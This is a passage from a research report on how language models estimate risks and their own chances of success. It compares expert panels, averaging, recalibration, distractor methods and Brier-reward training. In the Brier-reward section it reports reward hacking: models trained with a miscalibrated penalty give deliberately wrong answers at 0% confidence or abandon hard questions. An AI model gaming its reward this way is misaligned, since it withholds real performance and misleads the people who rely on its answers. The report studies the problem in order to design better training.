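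Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even if models turn out to forecast as well. Murray and colleagues argue that models only need to match people to be useful, since they can produce far more estimates. That is right if the models' errors are independent enough to average out. Otherwise, a thousand estimates could repeat the same misunderstanding throughout a risk model, as nearly happened with the payment rate.

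A mixed approach seems best on this evidence. Models could draft estimates for hundreds of factors and find ambiguous questions, while experts focus on the factors that affect the total most and those where models disagree. Experts should give their own numbers before they see the model's, so that the model's numbers don't anchor theirs.

### Many narrow questions or one overall question

The SaferAI method asks many narrow questions and calculates the total. In an online discussion, a critic suggested that experts would do better if researchers described an AI system's abilities in detail and asked directly for the annual damage. Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, replied that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. Krys also cited older studies in which breaking a question down produced better estimates.

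The critic's main concern was that multiplying separate averages ignores how criminals and companies respond. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence. An expert who gives an overall figure can take both effects into account.

For example, suppose it is equally likely that AI triples both the number of attacks and the damage per attack or changes neither. Each factor doubles on average, so multiplying the averages gives a fourfold increase in total damage. The correct average is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, because the two increases occur together. With three such factors, multiplying the averages gives 8, but the correct average is 14. A strong response from defenders would push this method toward overestimating the damage instead.

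SaferAI's calculation uses all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who gives high values throughout produces a high total. But it treats the uncertainties within each expert's answers as independent. Krys accepts that statistical methods could link them, but this would require more estimates, which might also be poor.

They also disagreed about what agreement on narrow questions means. The critic argued that if experts agree on every narrow answer but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a structure chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. Krys replied that experts who answer an overall question may be imagining different scenarios, so a narrow question makes it clearer what they disagree about. The ransom item partly supports both sides. The simulated experts interpreted it in two ways even though it was narrow, but its narrowness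 made it possible to find and fix the problem.

Krys acknowledged that SaferAI hadn't compared the two approaches, because experts' time is scarce and expensive. With language models, the comparison would cost very little. Researchers could ask for the total directly in some runs, calculate it from narrow answers in others, and compare the results. A large gap would show that at least one method is unreliable for that model, but not which one.

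Even if narrow questions don't improve the total, they help defenders decide where to spend money by showing which step contributes most to the risk. However, participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of adding ever more detail, because detailed results can look accurate when the data behind them is poor.

### What agreement with experts can establish

If a model's answers match a panel's on many questions, the model can probably predict how a similar panel would answer related questions. This is useful when a researcher needs a rough first version of an expert study. Agreement also makes it less likely that the model has badly misread the questions, although errors can cancel out, as Claude's did on the ransom item.

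Most of the apparent agreement with the experts required no judgement about AI, because the prompts include the figure for a world without AI and experts often stay close to it. On the ransom question, repeating that figure, $550,000, at all five capability levels would have given answers an average of 9% away from the experts' first-round medians, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1's reworded answers. Comparisons of this kind should always include the starting figure as a baseline.

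A model's agreement with experts can't show that the experts are right. Nine people who volunteered from a list of 43 may share the views of their profession, and a model trained on that profession's writing will probably share them too. The comparisons with experts also overlap, since both of Lorenz and Fritz's cybercrime comparisons use SaferAI's panels, and Fritz is a co-author of the SaferAI ransomware report.

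Disagreement with the experts doesn't prove the model wrong, either. The experts may be underestimating AI's effect on the number of attackers, and without outcomes to check against, counting how many forecasters favor each figure can't settle the difference between 30 and 175. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled studies that compare people's success with and without an AI system. Such studies would replace some estimates with measurements, but they are expensive, researchers can't run them on government spies, and they cover only systems that already exist.

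## Experiments in correcting the numbers

Improving the estimates would take fewer resources than running controlled studies. Researchers have tried averaging many answers, adjusting answers based on past results, and training models to state better percentages.

### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging several replies to the same question removes much of the chance variation between them, but not an error that all the replies share. Suppose an AI system would succeed at a task 50% of the time. Another model estimates this rate at 65% on average, and its answers have a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run. If $b$ is its average error on this question and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the expected squared error of an average of $N$ runs is

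$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{N}.$$

With $b=15$ and $s=10$, the typical error (the square root of this) is 18.0 points for one run, 15.7 for five and 15.1 for thirty. More runs cannot bring it below 15. The average would look precise, because repeated averages of thirty runs would nearly always fall within 4 points of 65%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 rough-estimation questions to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. About 91% of the variance in error came from mistakes that a model repeated in every run.

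Discussion between copies of a model didn't help much. After five copies had seen each other's answers and revised twice, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but changed the error of their average by at most about 1%.

These models answered without extended reasoning, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the strongest commercial models. Averaging should also help more when answers vary a lot between runs, as they did on Kauk's question about existential risk.

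### Averaging across models

Different models make partly different mistakes, so averaging their answers can reduce error, but the gain depends on how strongly their errors correlate, as with the 241 models in Kauk's survey. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula used for that survey, averaging three equally accurate models with this correlation lowers the typical error by 8%, and averaging any number lowers it by at most 12%. With a correlation of 0.2, which the paper gives as typical of human forecasters, averaging three would lower it by 32%.

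The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. If the error is the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1, even two forecasters who both give the true probability have identical errors. For example, when an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, both forecasts are 70 points too high. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions.

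Combining the most accurate models may bring the least benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when equally correlated models vote on an answer, the error rate can stay above zero however many are added.

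Results differ on whether a mixture of models can do better than the best single model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of a single model. But none of their 4,928 mixtures significantly improved on a team of copies of the most accurate model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which used questions from a forecasting tournament, found that five samples gave the best results when divided among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a specially trained open model.

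The models' relative accuracy may explain the difference. In the estimation study, the gaps in accuracy between models were larger than the gain from mixing them. When nobody can check the answer to a question, researchers don't know which model is best. Mixing is then a sensible default, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual models' squared errors.

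### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated percentage with the success rate observed at that percentage on tasks with known outcomes. In the ten-task example, the model solved 67% of the tasks it rated at 90% and 50% of those it rated at 60%, so 90% becomes 67% and 60% becomes 50%. On those ten tasks, ECE falls from 0.18 to 0 and the Brier score improves from 0.27 to 0.23. The AUROC stays at 0.58 because the tasks keep the same order.

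This map has no entry for a stated 75%. Platt scaling fills such gaps with a smooth curve. It takes the log odds of the stated probability $c$ and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to get a corrected probability $\hat c$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}=a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b.$$

The ten tasks give $a=0.39$ and $b=-0.16$, so a stated 75% becomes 57%. As long as $a$ is positive, a higher stated number always gives a higher corrected one. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), $a$ was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so recalibration did not change which answers the models ranked as most reliable.

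*Wired for Overconfidence* compares four methods on the stated confidence of small models. The researchers fitted each map on half of the questions and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen contain short factual questions.

| Model and questions | Before | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
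| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero, so it can't move a number from above 50% to below it. That probably explains its poor results in the first three rows, where the models were right less than half the time. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each number with the success rate in its bin. Both are flexible enough to fit chance patterns in small samples, and *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes them as unsuitable for software benchmarks of typical size. On MMLU, histogram binning made ECE worse.

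A map built from ten tasks would be very uncertain, since four successes in six attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 96%. Even a map built from thousands of tasks can fail when conditions change. If the model still states 90% on harder tasks but solves only a third of them, the map corrects the 90% to 67%, which is twice the true rate. On easier tasks, where the model solves 95%, the same correction makes it 28 points underconfident.

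The same percentage may correspond to a very different success rate in a new model. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both output 88% as their chance of success on a task that only GLM-5.2 could do. A new prompt can also shift all the numbers up or down.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested how well corrections to token confidence transfer on mathematics problems. When the model and the type of problem stayed the same, 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. For Llama 3.1 8B, a correction fitted on ordinary problems lowered the expected calibration error on harder ones by 0.21, but a correction fitted on hard problems raised the error on ordinary ones by 0.19.

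Corrections sometimes transferred much worse between models. One map fitted to Qwen3 4B raised Llama's ECE on the ordinary problems from 0.17 to about 0.82. Llama got 82% of those problems right, so giving every answer a confidence of zero would also have produced an ECE of about 0.82.

### Contracts before and after recalibration

An experiment from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, measured how recalibration affects a model's earnings. It was a simpler forerunner of Barkan and colleagues' nine-contract test. The models only estimated their chances of solving coding tasks, and the researchers used those estimates to decide which contracts to accept. If success pays $r$ and failure costs $k$, a contract is worth accepting when the chance of success is above

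$$\frac{k}{r+k}.$$

When success earns 1 and failure loses 1, the cut-off for accepting a contract is an estimated 50% chance of success. When the researchers used the estimates without correction and each model could do half the tasks, no model did better than accepting contracts at random. GPT-4.1's estimates all passed the cut-off, so it accepted every contract and made an average profit of zero.

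The researchers then recalibrated the decision by choosing the cut-off that earned the most for each model, given its actual results. For GPT-4.1 this was 97%, and its profit rose to about 0.10 per offer, compared with 0.50 for a perfect forecaster. Recalibration removed the effect of overconfidence, but GPT-4.1 was still poor at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The gain is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured the profit on the same tasks.

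Even the recalibrated estimates helped only when there was a fairly balanced mix of tasks the model could and couldn't solve. If it could solve nearly all of the tasks or hardly any, using its estimates to choose among them earned no more than accepting or declining them all.

### Weighting digits

Digit weighting, which turned a written 95 into 92 in an earlier example, uses the probabilities of the digits a model could have written, giving users more possible cut-offs. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured its benefit with an accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a user discards more of the least confident ones. The area under the curve rose by 2.3 points, with no extra runs of the model.

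The result of such a comparison depends on how researchers draw the curve. A model that states only eight values allows few cut-offs, and straight lines between them imply accuracies that no available cut-off gives. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead of straight lines, confidence based on agreement between repeated answers went from the best method to the worst.

Digit weighting can't correct a stated confidence when the model puts nearly all the probability on the wrong digits. If those digits are 9 and 5, the weighted result is still about 95%, even if the model is right only half the time.

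### Comparing an answer with invented alternatives

A model may give high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that knows nothing about a person but assigns 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains.

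Their method has the model invent alternative answers, called distractors, and rate each one separately. If $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer and $c_1$ to $c_K$ are the confidences in the distractors, the corrected confidence is

$$c'=\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\;c_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kc_k\right)}.$$

A separate small model gives each distractor a weight $w_k$, which is small if the distractor repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer. If the model being tested gives its answer 90% and gives two distinct, contradictory distractors 60% and 30%, the total is 180% and the corrected confidence is 90/180, or 50%. The full method then averages this with the share of repeated answers that agree with the main one. If three of five agree, the result is the average of 50% and 60%, or 55%.

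Rating the candidates separately matters because a model that sees them all together can simply make its numbers add up to 100%. The table compares methods on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

| Method | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
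| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Full distractor method, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Full distractor method, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

For someone who sees only a model's text, the distractor method gives better-calibrated numbers than counting agreement, but is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also can't detect a firm misconception. If a model assigns 95% to a wrong answer and close to 0% to every alternative, the total is already about 100%, so the correction changes almost nothing.

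### Predicting a range of scores

Confidence is ambiguous when an answer can be partly right. For a long report, 80% confidence could mean the chance that everything in it is correct, or the share of it that is correct. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts the quality score that a summary, translation, piece of code or other long output would receive, with a 95% range around the prediction.

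For each output that already has a score, the researchers collect the model's stated confidence or a measure of how much repeated outputs agree. They fit a regression that predicts the scores from these signals, then use it to predict the score of a new output. If the regression predicts 0.70 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% range is about 0.50 to 0.90.

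Hsu and colleagues report that as few as 16 scored examples are enough for useful predictions. Giving a language model the same kind of examples and asking it directly for a score and range worked less consistently.

Sixteen examples are too few to check whether the 95% ranges are accurate. If the ranges contained the score only 90% of the time, all 16 would still contain it in about 19% of such tests. The method also needs a finished output, so it can't help someone decide whether to attempt a task.

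### Training with a Brier reward

Developers can also try to improve the numbers during training, by changing what they reward in reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right and, as before, let $c$ be the stated confidence and $z$ the outcome, 1 or 0. A reward for correctness alone is $R=z$, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p.$$

The reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, whether 10% or 99%, so the model has no incentive to state its true probability.

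Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error that the Brier score uses, which gives $R=z-(c-z)^2$. The expected reward is now

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. At $c=p$ the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

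The correctness reward is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the best possible reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being correct, stated at 60% confidence, earns −0.24 on average, since the expected reward at $c=p$ is $-p(1-p)$.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this problem in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small Qwen model trained with the Brier penalty alone got almost every question wrong on all four question sets. When they combined the correctness reward with a penalty twice as large, the expected reward became $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on difficult questions. On one set, this model's accuracy was 53% on the easiest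 questions and 10% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% after training for correctness alone.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: correct | ECE | AUROC |
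|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of question. ECE on the other sets was half that of the untrained model but seven times the ECE on HotpotQA. On new questions, the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

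The Brier reward mattered much more than instructions to think about uncertainty. Adding such instructions to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing them from the model trained with the Brier reward raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Averaging several confidence estimates for the same answer gave a further modest improvement.

### Why training leaves the numbers bunched together

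Wang and colleagues explain that this kind of training is limited because a model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Before training, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model that almost never writes 30% rarely has a chance to learn that 30% would have received a higher reward. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

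One remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong). For a question the model solves 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The model learns to give low confidence values from its wrong answers, but it doesn't learn to copy their reasoning.

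The researchers tried this preparation before five methods of confidence training. It improved average ECE and AUROC for all five, on mathematics and on other subjects. The results for the Brier reward are typical:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Brier reward | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
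| Preparation, then Brier reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

AUROC stayed flat during the training run that Wang and colleagues plot, but the Brier reward alone raised it in these final results, so their claim that such training doesn't help a model separate right from wrong answers is too strong. The training questions were about mathematics. On other subjects, AUROC rose less, and the preparation by itself lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61. Even with the preparation, ECE on those subjects remained about twice as high as in mathematics.

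All these experiments trained fairly small open models to rate answers they had just given. None of the experiments tested whether the training improves predictions about other AI systems or about jobs.

### Estimates with no known outcome

Recalibration, predicted score ranges and Brier training all require past successes and failures or scored work, so researchers can't fit them directly to estimates of how much of a payroll clerk's job AI can do, or of how likely AI is to cause an epidemic. They could fit a map on benchmark tasks and apply it to such estimates, but this assumes that the model makes the same kind of error on both. Ma and colleagues' maps sometimes failed even when fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another.

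Averaging, digit weighting and distractor normalisation don't require known outcomes, so researchers can apply them to any suitable estimate. But without outcomes, researchers can't tell whether the corrected number is closer to the truth. They can only check whether the numbers are consistent, for example by asking a model in separate conversations for the probability that AI can do less than 20% of a job, 20% to 40%, and so on up to 100%. If the five probabilities add up to 180%, dividing each by 1.8 makes them consistent, but researchers still won't know which ones were too high.
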